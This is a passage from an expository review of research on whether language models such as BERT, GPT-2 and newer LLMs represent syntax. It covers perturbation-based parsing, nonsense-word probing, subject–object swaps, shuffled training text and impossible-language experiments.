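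The effect is probably small for Li and Lu. They had only 12 BERT layers to choose from, and the best was the tenth in English and the tenth or eleventh in the eight other languages. They also squared the distance because that had worked better in preliminary tests on the Penn Treebank. Squaring added 1.4 points in English but nothing on average in the other languages, so those 1.4 points may come from tuning.

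Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary parser on the same 1,700 sentences, and it scored between 81 and 85. Training is therefore the better use of those sentences for anyone who wants a parser, but the parser's score is not evidence about what BERT has learned.

A more serious concern is how much of the structure comes from the procedure rather than from BERT. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that their parser "is not tabula rasa", because its tests build in assumptions about what a constituent is like, and the same is true of Li and Lu's. The search adds structure too. When Cao and colleagues used each test alone to accept or reject spans, without requiring the accepted spans to form a tree, the F1 scores were between 11 and 21. The score was 48 when the parser combined the tests and had to produce a tree. A search that can only return trees will return one for any model, so the evidence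 about BERT is how well the trees match the treebank, not the fact that the output is nested.

Running the perturbations on an untrained copy of BERT would help separate the network's contribution from the procedure's, but Li and Lu report no such control. Results from another method suggest that an untrained network would do badly. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, built trees by measuring how much neighbouring words differ in their vectors or attention weights. XLNet scored about 20 with random weights, hardly better than random trees (18.1), and 40.1 with trained weights. But their method does not favour spans at the edge of a sentence as moving does, so the control is still worth running.

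Li and Lu show that constituents usually have lower distortion scores than non-constituents of the same length, in English and in the eight other languages. This is good evidence of sensitivity to something correlated with constituency. But they don't control for how familiar word pairs are, and "a film" and "this afternoon" are much more common than "film this". Alleman and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity would explain only part of such a difference, but those results come from swapping neighbouring words, not from these perturbations.

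An F1 score of 49 also means that about half of the structure is missing or wrong. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the treebank often groups three or more words or phrases at one level and a binary tree can't. Cao and colleagues calculated that the best possible binary trees would score 84.3. Even against that ceiling, the parser makes too many errors for its trees to be a reliable description of English. The trees also lack labels and rules. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) notes that this whole family of methods can produce trees without necessarily learning a grammar of reusable categories and rule probabilities.

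Calling BERT a "parser" also suggests that it works out a parse in order to predict words. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) asked whether it could in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* They proved that for text generated by a probabilistic grammar, the Inside-Outside algorithm allows the best possible prediction of a masked word. This algorithm calculates how likely each span is to be a constituent of each type. Training a model to predict masked words could therefore lead it to learn something similar.

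Running the algorithm exactly for a grammar of English would take about 1,600 attention heads in every layer, whereas the small BERT has 12. Zhao and colleagues designed an approximate version that needs only 15 heads per layer and still parses with an F1 score above 70. But it needs two layers per word, so a 25-word sentence takes 50 layers, about four times as many as the small BERT has. A smaller design may exist. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on text from an artificial grammar, probes could recover approximate trees and the algorithm's span probabilities from the models' vectors. This makes implicit parsing plausible, though English is not generated by such a grammar, and finding the probabilities in the vectors doesn't show that the model uses them.

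Training on masked words doesn't always lead to tree-like processing. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used a test similar to the isolation test. They blocked attention to the words around a span instead of masking those words, then looked for the tree whose span vectors changed least. They also compared that tree's score with the average for random trees. Without this comparison, a model that ignored all context would look perfectly tree-like, because isolating a span would never change its vectors.

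They trained small networks on three tasks, such as translating questions about geography into logical formulas. Seven of the eight networks became more tree-like during training, and on two of the tasks the trees got closer to the correct ones. When they trained networks to fill in masked words from two of the same datasets, the trees never became more accurate. These datasets are tiny compared with BERT's training text, so BERT may well differ. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), language models began to generalise according to hierarchical structure only after extremely long training. The same measure of tree-likeness identified the network depth that was best for this kind of generalisation.

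### Extending the method to autoregressive models

Li and Lu acknowledge that their method is limited to masked models. Their perturbations don't transfer easily to autoregressive models, where a change never affects the vectors of earlier words. Replacing any span at the end of the sentence would therefore cause no distortion, so "film this afternoon" would pass the replacement test as easily as "this afternoon". Ordinary autoregressive models also haven't learned to treat a mask as a gap.

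This difficulty comes from the test and doesn't imply that autoregressive models know less syntax. Kim and colleagues' method doesn't perturb the input and works on both types of model. It scored 37.1 with GPT-2 and 39.4 with a larger version, against 32.4 and 34.2 for the two sizes of BERT. They used parsed sentences to choose the layer, attention head and distance measure from about 350 combinations for a 12-layer model, so tuning could have helped them more than it helped Li and Lu.

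The closest extension of the constituency tests uses a model's output instead of its vectors. Chen and colleagues, who had rerun Li and Lu's parser, asked the chat model GPT-3.5 to rewrite each sentence in several ways while keeping its meaning. "John ate an apple this evening" might become a question, a passive sentence, or "This evening, John ate an apple". A span's score is the share of the rewritten sentences in which it reappears intact, so "an apple", which reappears in most of them, scores higher than "ate an". The parser picks the tree whose spans have the highest total score.

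This gave an F1 score of 52.9 in English and an average of 50.1 across the eight languages Li and Lu tested. Instructions to move phrases were the most useful of the six kinds in every language. Movement was generally the most useful perturbation for BERT too. Chen and colleagues also found that noun and prepositional phrases reappear more often than verb phrases and clauses of the same length. That may help explain why so many methods miss verb phrases, which are easily broken up when a sentence changes form.

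When asked directly to write out the parse tree, GPT-3.5 scored 36.2, below right-branching trees. The model kept phrases together when it rewrote sentences but was poor at describing those phrases, so a chat model's explicit parses can understate the syntax in its behaviour. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at both.

Researchers have continued to use trained probes to study the internal vectors of newer autoregressive models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applied them to 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. In every model, the probes detected the boundaries of "phases", which are units inside the clause in one theory of grammar. Probes avoid the problem of perturbing the input to a model that reads only from left to right, but Hewitt and Liang's objection to probes still applies.

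## Changing the words while keeping the parse

Most of the experiments so far moved or masked words and tested for a large effect when the change broke up a phrase. An experimenter can also do the reverse and replace the words of a sentence while keeping its parse. If a model represents syntax separately from the meanings of words, its representation of the parse should remain.

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it makes no sense. English speakers can tell that "ideas" is the subject of "sleep" even though ideas don't sleep. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) turned this observation into a test of language models.

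### Agreement in nonsense sentences

Gulordava and colleagues tested agreement, such as that between a singular subject and a singular verb. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could prefer "bark" to "barks" because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without working out which noun is the subject. To remove this shortcut, they replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same class and grammatical form, and left words like "the" and "for" in place. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network read everything up to the last word and passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find". At least three words separated the two that had to agree.

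They tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and compared them with a model based on counts of sequences of up to five words. For Italian, they also gave the task to native speakers. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
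| Word-sequence counts, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| People, original sentences | 94.5 | – | – | – |
| People, nonsense | 88.4 | – | – | – |

The LSTM did far better than the word counts could explain. In Italian, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on nonsense sentences, and the speakers' accuracy fell by 6.1. Nonsense makes agreement harder for people too, so a moderate fall doesn't show that a model lacks syntax.

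The English result is less informative than it looks, because it rests on 41 original sentences and the average combines two opposite changes. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is", accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When the two agreeing words were verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues explain the rise by ambiguous words. In "if you have any questions or need", the last word could be a noun, so "needs" would also be acceptable. The random replacements removed many such ambiguities.

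### Replacing words with pseudowords

Agreement tests examine a model's predictions. Maudslay and Cotterell applied the same idea to its vectors and went further by using pseudowords, which look like English but have no meaning. Researchers call such text Jabberwocky, after the Lewis Carroll poem that is full of pseudowords. Maudslay and Cotterell replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank of web text, adding regular endings to the pseudowords where the grammar needed them. To give an invented example, "The tall students watch old movies" could become "The glay frints chulk smoad drebs".

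They trained two probes on ordinary sentences only, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which they scored by the rank correlation between its predicted distances and the true tree distances. The other, the perceptron probe, also predicts distances, but it is trained to recover the correct tree, so they scored it by UUAS. A probe that relied only on syntax would do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

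Scores fell with both probes when the words were changed. With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points. BERT still led by 20.4 points over a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions and had no information about context. The meanings of the replaced words cannot explain this large lead.

The structural probe gave weaker results. The best simple baseline ignored the words and used the most common links for sentences of each length. Changing the words cut BERT's lead over this baseline from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. But these leads were small even on ordinary sentences, so the measure can't easily distinguish a model that has learned syntax from one that hasn't.

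Maudslay and Cotterell pointed out that the probes may be responsible for the fall in performance, so they did not conclude that the models lack syntax. Meaning helps to find the parse of an ordinary sentence, so a probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to use it, even if the vectors also contain the parse in a form that doesn't depend on meaning. Settling this would require training the probes on Jabberwocky as well, and they had too few pseudowords for that. They claimed only that these probes don't isolate syntax, so nobody should cite them as evidence about syntax alone.

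They also thought the probes' task was too easy. A five-word sentence has over a billion possible trees if one counts the direction and type of each link, but only 125 if one ignores them. Some of those 125 are much more common than others, so a probe can partly succeed by learning which ones are common.

However, pseudowords can also remove information about word class. "Students" can only be a noun, but "frints" in the example could be a plural noun or a verb with "the glay" as its subject. A reader has to infer the class of each new word from its ending and its neighbours, which sometimes leave it ambiguous. Word class is part of syntax, so some of the fall may come from sentences that have become harder to parse by any method.

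The way the models split words into pieces is also a problem. When a model split a word, Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector of the first piece. Most words in the training sentences are common enough to stay whole, but a pseudoword would usually be split, so the probe got the vector of a fragment such as "fr". That vector can contain information about the rest of the word in BERT, but not in GPT-2, which may partly explain why GPT-2 did so badly.

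### Replacing words with other real words

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with other words from the treebank, rather than with pseudowords. Each new word had to have occurred elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. With two thirds replaced, "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board" became "Mesnil Vitulli, 9.76 beers state-owned, ca succeed either board".

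They then trained linear probes on three tasks. The first was to name the smallest constituent that contains two given words, for example a noun phrase. The second was to say whether a word begins a phrase, continues it, ends it or forms one by itself. The third was to predict enough about each pair of neighbouring words to rebuild the whole constituency tree with its labels. In this table, each probe's training and test sentences had the same share of replaced words:

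| Task and model | Intact text | One third replaced | Two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared constituent, RoBERTa (accuracy) | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.7 |
| Place in the phrase, RoBERTa (accuracy) | 95.9 | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| Full tree, RoBERTa (F1) | 82.6 | 77.8 | 72.8 |
| Full tree, BERT with random weights (F1) | 51.4 | 46.1 | 44.7 |

The full-tree scores can't be compared with Li and Lu's much lower 49.0, because these probes learned from about 38,000 parsed sentences. The randomised model is a fairer comparison. RoBERTa led it by 31 points on intact text and by 28 when two thirds of the words were new. The randomised model keeps BERT's fixed word vectors, so the lead comes from what RoBERTa learned to do with words in context.

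Arps and colleagues concluded that the models do learn constituency and that it can be separated from meaning in the vectors, which is the opposite of what many readers concluded from Jabberwocky. Another of their results supports this better than the table does. Probes trained on text with two thirds of its words replaced scored 78.3 on ordinary sentences, only about four points below probes trained on ordinary text. Training on near-nonsense gives a probe little chance to learn how meaning helps with parsing, so most of its accuracy on ordinary text can't depend on having learned this.

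The altered sentence in the example is ungrammatical. It contains "ca succeed", where "ca" is a fragment of "can't", which the treebank splits in two. The method replaced function words as well as content words and did not correct the grammar afterwards. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences may be ungrammatical, so bad grammar may explain part of the ten-point fall in F1.

Arps and colleagues' evidence that different neurons carry syntax and meaning is weaker. They ranked RoBERTa's neurons by their importance to the probe that places words in phrases. Of the top tenth on ordinary text, only 21% were also in the top tenth when two thirds of the words were replaced. But the top tenths for the two altered versions of the treebank shared only 27% of their neurons, although both should have favoured syntax, so the rankings may be unstable. They also found that a random 20–30% of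 the neurons was enough to match the full set on this task, which suggests that the information is spread widely.

### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could matter.

| | Maudslay and Cotterell | Arps and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New words | Pseudowords | Real words from the same dependency context |
| Probes trained on | Ordinary text | Ordinary text, or text altered in the same way |
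| Task | Distances and links in dependency trees | Labelled constituents |
| Word in several pieces | First piece only | Average of the pieces |

Arps and colleagues pointed to the kind of word as an explanation. Words like "beers" and "succeed" appear many times in a model's training data, so the model has learned how they behave in a sentence, whereas a given pseudoword probably never appears there. Retraining the probe may also explain the difference, since a retrained probe can stop using cues that no longer work. The 2022 study can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't report how a probe trained on intact text performs on altered text.

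The follow-up *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) again used real words, but it kept the probes fixed after training them on ordinary text, as Maudslay and Cotterell had. Its English sentences came from the same treebank as theirs. The probe had to find each word's head and was scored by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words given the correct head. On the nonce sentences, UAS fell by 3.8 points with multilingual BERT and by 3.6 with each of the small English versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

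These drops are about a quarter the size of the 15.4-point drop in the Jabberwocky experiment, although the probe wasn't retrained in either case. Retraining is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. The pseudowords, or how they were fed to the probe, probably account for most of it. The comparison isn't exact, since the follow-up used smaller models, a different probe and a score that counts direction.

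Across the follow-up's five languages (Arabic, English, French, German and Russian), the loss was 3.2 to 7.3 points for multilingual BERT and 5.4 to 12.6 points for mGPT, a multilingual autoregressive model. Arabic had the largest loss in both models. mGPT's vector for a word contains no information about the words after it, so the probe may have to infer them from the word itself, which is harder in nonsense sentences.

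The follow-up also took more care over grammar. It replaced only content words, chose the right inflected forms, and made repairs such as changing "an" to "a" before a consonant. Linguistically trained annotators accepted 78% of its English sentences as grammatical, compared with 36% of those made by Gulordava and colleagues' method. In German, the figures were 73% and 10%. The samples were small, with 39 English and 153 German sentences.

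"It stays the shuttle" is syntactically odd as well as meaningless, because "stay" doesn't normally take an object of that kind. When Arps and colleagues chose replacements by word class and form alone, without checking the dependency context, their probes lost more accuracy. Some of the apparent dependence on meaning in the earlier tests may therefore come from verbs having the wrong number or type of dependents.

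Good results from a probe still don't guarantee good predictions. The follow-up cites two studies by Lasri and others on agreement in nonsense sentences. In one, BERT chose the right verb form only when the sentence had a simple structure. In the other, BERT's accuracy generally fell more than people's, whereas the Italian LSTM's fell about as much as people's.

### Swapping the subject and the object

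All these replacements produce text that would rarely appear in a model's training data. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald raised this objection in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, and looked for sentences of real words whose meanings suggest different grammatical roles from those in the parse. Their example "The onion chopped the chef" has the same tree shape as "The chef chopped the onion", with the two nouns swapped.

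For each layer of BERT and GPT-2, a small probe learned to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary sentences. Another probe learned the same task from the fixed word vectors, before the model adds any position or context. Its prediction served as the noun's usual role, probably subject for "chef" and object for "onion".

They first divided the nouns in natural sentences by whether each noun had its usual grammatical role. When it did, the probe identified the role reliably at every layer. When it didn't, the early layers still reflected the usual role, so the probe got the actual role wrong. The actual role emerged gradually through the first half of the network, and the probe could identify it reliably only in later layers. Most nouns in ordinary text have their usual role, so the probe's average accuracy over all nouns is high from the start, which would wrongly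 suggest that the lowest layers already represent the grammar of the sentence.

In natural sentences, the other words might reveal that a noun has an unusual role. Swapping the nouns rules this out, because the two versions contain exactly the same words and only their order shows which noun is the subject. The probes, still trained on ordinary sentences, identified the roles correctly in the later layers in both versions. A noun's vector in those layers therefore depends on its place in the sentence as well as on which noun it is.

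A model could achieve this by treating the earlier noun as the subject, without parsing the sentence. To test this explanation, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. For nouns in unusual roles, accuracy fell close to chance. They concluded that rough position isn't enough.

This control is weaker than it seems, because such a scramble can reverse the order of the nouns in a short clause. In "The chef chopped the onion", "chef" can move two places to the right and "onion" two to the left, so that "onion" comes before "chef". A cleaner test would use grammatical sentences in which the object precedes the subject, as in "the onion that the chef chopped".

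GPT-2 and BERT also differ in which words can affect a vector. In GPT-2, the vector for "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" depends only on "The onion", not on the verb or object. The probe can succeed there if GPT-2 represents nouns near the start of a sentence as likely subjects. BERT's vector can depend on the whole clause, so its result is better evidence about syntax.

The swaps can also create mismatches, because they move only the nouns and leave their modifiers behind. "This video shows a more realistic approach to playing Quidditch" becomes "This approach shows a more realistic video to playing Quidditch", where "to playing Quidditch" no longer fits. This probably makes the task harder, so it doesn't undermine the positive result.

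The grammatical subject of a sentence is not always the one who acts. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used passives to separate the two in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event in a different construction, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the event but keeps the construction. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models, Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Persimmon (eight billion).

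In all four models, the similarity between whole-sentence vectors depended on the construction, not on who saved whom. People's similarity ratings did reflect who saved whom. Denning and colleagues standardised each feature first, so a few extreme dimensions can't explain the result. This doesn't contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues, who asked about grammatical subjects and examined the vectors of single nouns. Some attention heads in Denning and colleagues' models did distinguish the rescuer from the rescued, whatever the construction. The models can therefore extract this information, but it has little influence on the whole-sentence vector.

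### Nonsense text and larger models

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* bears indirectly on the Jabberwocky result. It trained structural probes on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large, then examined which links the probes missed. Accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the linked words were, but it fell steeply as the words got further apart and as the link lay deeper in the parse tree. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse".

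The paper suggests that such probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences. That is plausible, but a sensible sentence with an unexpected word is much less disturbed than a sentence in which no content word makes sense.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) give more direct evidence from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For each sentence, they found the one with the nearest vector, then checked whether the partners of those two sentences were also close to each other. The score is 0 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. It was above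 0.7 in every layer when they kept the vectors of the last six word pieces separate, and above 0.4 when they averaged the vectors, which loses most of the information about order.

They then tried to remove syntax from the vectors. Averaging many sentences with the same word classes should cancel their meanings and leave what they share. If $X$ is the vector of a sentence and $S$ is the average for its pattern, the vector without that component is

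$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\,S.$$

To remove meaning, they did the same with the average of the sentence's translations into six languages. They measured the effect on two tasks, which were to identify the pattern of word classes with a linear probe and to find the sentence's paraphrase among the three most similar candidates. These are the results for the best layer:

| Component removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
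|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Average for the sentence's own pattern | 10% | 90% |
| Average for a random pattern | 81% | 85% |
| Average of the sentence's translations | 85% | 66% |

Each removal damaged only the task it should damage. The separation was less clean when Acevedo and colleagues went back to their nearest-neighbour measure. Removing meaning still had little effect on the similarity between sentences with the same pattern, but removing the pattern made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers. They found broadly similar results in two smaller models, Qwen2 and Gemma 3.

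A sequence of word classes is an imperfect proxy for a parse, because two sentences can share the sequence but differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify the verb, while in "I liked the twist in the plot", they modify "the twist". Acevedo and colleagues checked examples and found that each pattern in their data usually had one structure. Their paired sentences therefore usually share a parse, but this doesn't show that the vectors contain anything beyond the sequence of word classes. The high scores in the earliest layers, where words have had little influence on one another, suggest that much of the similarity comes from that sequence. Pairs with the same sequence of word classes but different parses would provide a stricter test.

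Other recent work does use pseudowords. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars whose rules depend on hierarchical structure with artificial ones whose rules depend on linear word order. Models did better on the hierarchical grammars. This advantage shrank with Jabberwocky sentences but remained in every model, so it depends only partly on familiar words.

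However, pseudowords may not remove meaning from the input if the model is capable. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave large language models text in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words, and asked them to translate it into normal English. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". They attribute this to the structural patterns that remain in the text. They tested the models' written output, not their vectors, but if a model can infer the missing meanings as it processes the text, a probe that succeeds on its Jabberwocky vectors may still be using meaning.

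## Models trained on scrambled sentences

Most of the experiments so far changed the sentences given to a trained model. Researchers can also perturb the training text, which provides a control for the tests themselves. If a model trained only on scrambled sentences passes a test for syntax, passing that test doesn't show that a model has learned syntax from word order.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) applied this control to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They trained it from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, once in normal order and once with the words of each sentence shuffled so that no word kept its original position. In other versions, they kept blocks of two, three or four words together and shuffled the blocks. As a baseline, they trained a model on words drawn at random according to their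 frequency. That model could learn which words are common, but not which ones occur in the same sentence.

### Trained probes and predictions disagree

The table gives percentages for five of these models. The paraphrase task (PAWS) is to decide whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing. The probes predict each word's head in the Penn Treebank, and their scores are unlabeled attachment scores (UAS). The last two columns, which involve no probe, show how often the model gives a grammatical word a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50. In the agreement test, another noun comes between the subject and its verb.

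| Training text | Paraphrases | Larger probe | Linear probe | Verb agreement | Other grammatical contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 94.5 | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Blocks of four shuffled | 94.3 | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Blocks of two shuffled | 93.5 | 84.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 74.0 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.7 | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 58.6 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

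On the paraphrase task and six others, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points below the normal model on average. But Sinha and colleagues trained each model further on normally ordered examples of a task before testing it, so the model could learn about word order during that stage. When they shuffled those examples too, accuracy fell noticeably on most of the tasks. We can therefore infer little from high task scores about what a model learned from its original training text.

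Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, yet probe scores barely differed between normal training and training on shuffled blocks. With blocks of four, the linear probe scored the same as on the normal model. Full shuffling clearly lowered scores, by eight or nine points, but the random-word model did just as well as the fully shuffled one. A probe can thus reach a UAS of 80 with vectors from a model that had almost no chance to learn how words combine. Presumably the probe learns which kinds of words attach to which from about 40,000 parsed sentences, in line with Hewitt and Liang's objection.

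When the models had to predict words, the normal one did far better than the scrambled ones. On verb agreement, it scored 24 points higher than the model trained on blocks of four, although the two had scored almost the same on the probes. The ranking among the scrambled models is less meaningful, since even the random-word model scored 65.4 on agreement and scores varied by several points between training runs. The comparison on nonsense sentences from Gulordava and colleagues is uninformative, because even the normal model scored only 68.7, with a standard deviation of 11.6 over three runs.

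High probe accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model learned syntax from word order. The probe results also don't show that RoBERTa lacks syntax. The model trained on normal sentences had learned things about grammar that those trained on scrambled sentences hadn't, and the probes were poor at detecting them.

The models trained on scrambled sentences may have learned to put the words back in order. Sinha and colleagues had used the same random seed for every sentence, so sentences of equal length could have received the same rearrangement, which a model might learn to undo. They retrained the fully shuffled model with varied seeds, and most task scores hardly changed. The paper describes the variation in two ways, as a new seed for every sentence and as a new seed for each section of the text. If the second description is right, the rearrangement stayed regular within each section,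 so the retraining is a weaker test of whether the model learned to undo it.

### How word order survived the shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words and only then split rare words into pieces, so the pieces of a word such as "neighbourhood" would stay together in order. This taught the model that adjacent positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

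To test the effect of removing cues to word order, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller models and compared their vectors for different positions. A model that has learned about distance should give nearby positions related vectors. Shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words weakened this pattern but did not remove it. It disappeared only when they replaced the text with random words, keeping the sentence lengths the same.

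The remaining cue was sentence length. Words like "thank" are typical of short sentences, and positions far from the start exist only in long ones, so different positions tend to hold different words. Ravishankar and colleagues drew random words from one distribution for short sentences and another for long ones, and the pattern reappeared. They did not test these small models on language tasks, so it is unclear how much the leaks contributed to Sinha and colleagues' scores.

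They also trained a linear classifier on the full-sized models' vectors to tell which of two words comes first in an ordinary sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the fully shuffled one, and 50% (chance) for a model trained on normal text without position vectors. The shuffled model's score may not reflect any knowledge of English word order, because the model receives each word's position as part of its input and the classifier can succeed if the model merely passes that on.

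Their results on harder tasks are more persuasive. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who explained the theory to work out who "he" is. The normal model scored 73.5% on one set of such sentences, while the model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored 62.9%, even after further training on normal examples. The average gap over six tasks that depend on context in this way was 8.1 points.

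They also grouped the dependency links by length. For links between neighbouring words, a probe did nearly as well on the fully shuffled model as on the normal one, but it generally did worse on longer links. This difference is hard to see in an overall UAS because so many links in English are short.

### Learning an altered English

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn "impossible" languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues used GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it, whereas RoBERTa sees the words on both sides of a gap. They trained small GPT-2 models on about 100 million words of English, altered in various ways, and tracked the models' perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model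 is choosing between at each step, so a lower number means better prediction.

Throughout training, models learned normal English more easily than any shuffled version. A fresh random shuffle of every sentence was the hardest to learn, followed by a fixed shuffle for each sentence length and then by shuffles within small windows, which got easier as the window shrank. Reversing sentences or moving the marker for a verb's number and tense four words to the right made much less difference, although moving the marker made the models worse at predicting where it would appear.

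Some of this ranking has nothing to do with syntax. A sentence of ten different words has 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders, so choosing one at random can add as much as $\log_2 10! \approx 22$ bits of uncertainty, or 2.2 bits per word, which no learner could remove. A fixed shuffle for each length adds almost no uncertainty to the text as a whole. But GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, and early in a sentence those don't show how long it will be, and therefore which shuffle applies. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the hard languages are simply more complex or random. Kallini and colleagues themselves suspect that GPT-2 learns text more easily when words that predict each other are close together, which needn't involve parsing.

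The rule about verb markers seems to be a better test because it counts words where a human grammar would use phrases, but it also changes the marker's distance from the verb. The normal version puts the marker right after the verb, and the altered version puts it four words later. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) credits this objection to the linguist Tim Hunter. A fair control would place the marker just as far from the verb, but by a rule based on constituents.

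In an appendix, Kallini and colleagues tested whether the altered training had damaged the models' representation of constituents. They used a linear probe to predict the type of a constituent, such as "strawberry ice cream", from its vectors. The probe's accuracy was about the same whether the model was trained on normal English, reversed English or English with displaced verb markers. The one clear exception was a model without position vectors trained on half-reversed sentences, for which accuracy was lower only during the first 2,000 of 3,000 training steps.

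This result is weaker evidence that probes ignore word order than the results from Sinha and colleagues' probes, which had to find the links themselves. The altered languages in this test were mild. The test left out the shuffled languages, which have no intact constituents to label. Moving a verb marker leaves nearly all the words in their normal order, and a full reversal keeps every constituent together. The task was also easy, since the probe received the correct string and could often predict its type from the words.

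### Other languages and larger models

Attempts to repeat the GPT-2 result in other languages have given conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained small GPT-2 models on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had lower perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version of it. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring word pieces gave slightly lower perplexity than the real language, but the difference was not significant. However, perplexity did not separate real languages from altered ones when different languages were compared. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three.

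Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons in nine languages and found the real language easier in only 28, no better than chance (p = 0.892). More than half of the failures came from two of the six alterations, full reversal and swapping the first and third words of each sentence. With each of these, the real version was easier in only two of the nine languages. Swapping two words by a fixed rule leaves most of a sentence intact, so it adds little difficulty for a model. With the other four alterations, the real language was easier in 24 of 36 comparisons.

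Differences in how the studies split text may explain some of the remaining conflict. Yang and colleagues shuffled pieces of words, whereas Ziv and colleagues split the text only at spaces. When Mayer Martins and colleagues compared the two methods in ten languages, shuffling pieces made the text harder to predict than shuffling whole words, especially in languages like Finnish that have many pieces per word. But irregular order hurt performance even when words stayed whole, so splitting can't be the entire explanation. Ziv and colleagues also trained without gradually raising the learning rate at the start, and they acknowledge that such choices could change the results. Fully reversing the text had very little effect on Mayer Martins and colleagues' models, which is consistent with the direction of its effect varying across other studies.

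Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, extended the comparison to larger models. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was than on matching normal English, in per cent:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random shuffle for each sentence | 84 | 92 | 39 |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58 | 37 | 17 |
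| Every second piece first, then the rest | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Order reversed after a random point | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Verb marker four words late | 33 | 13 | 1 |

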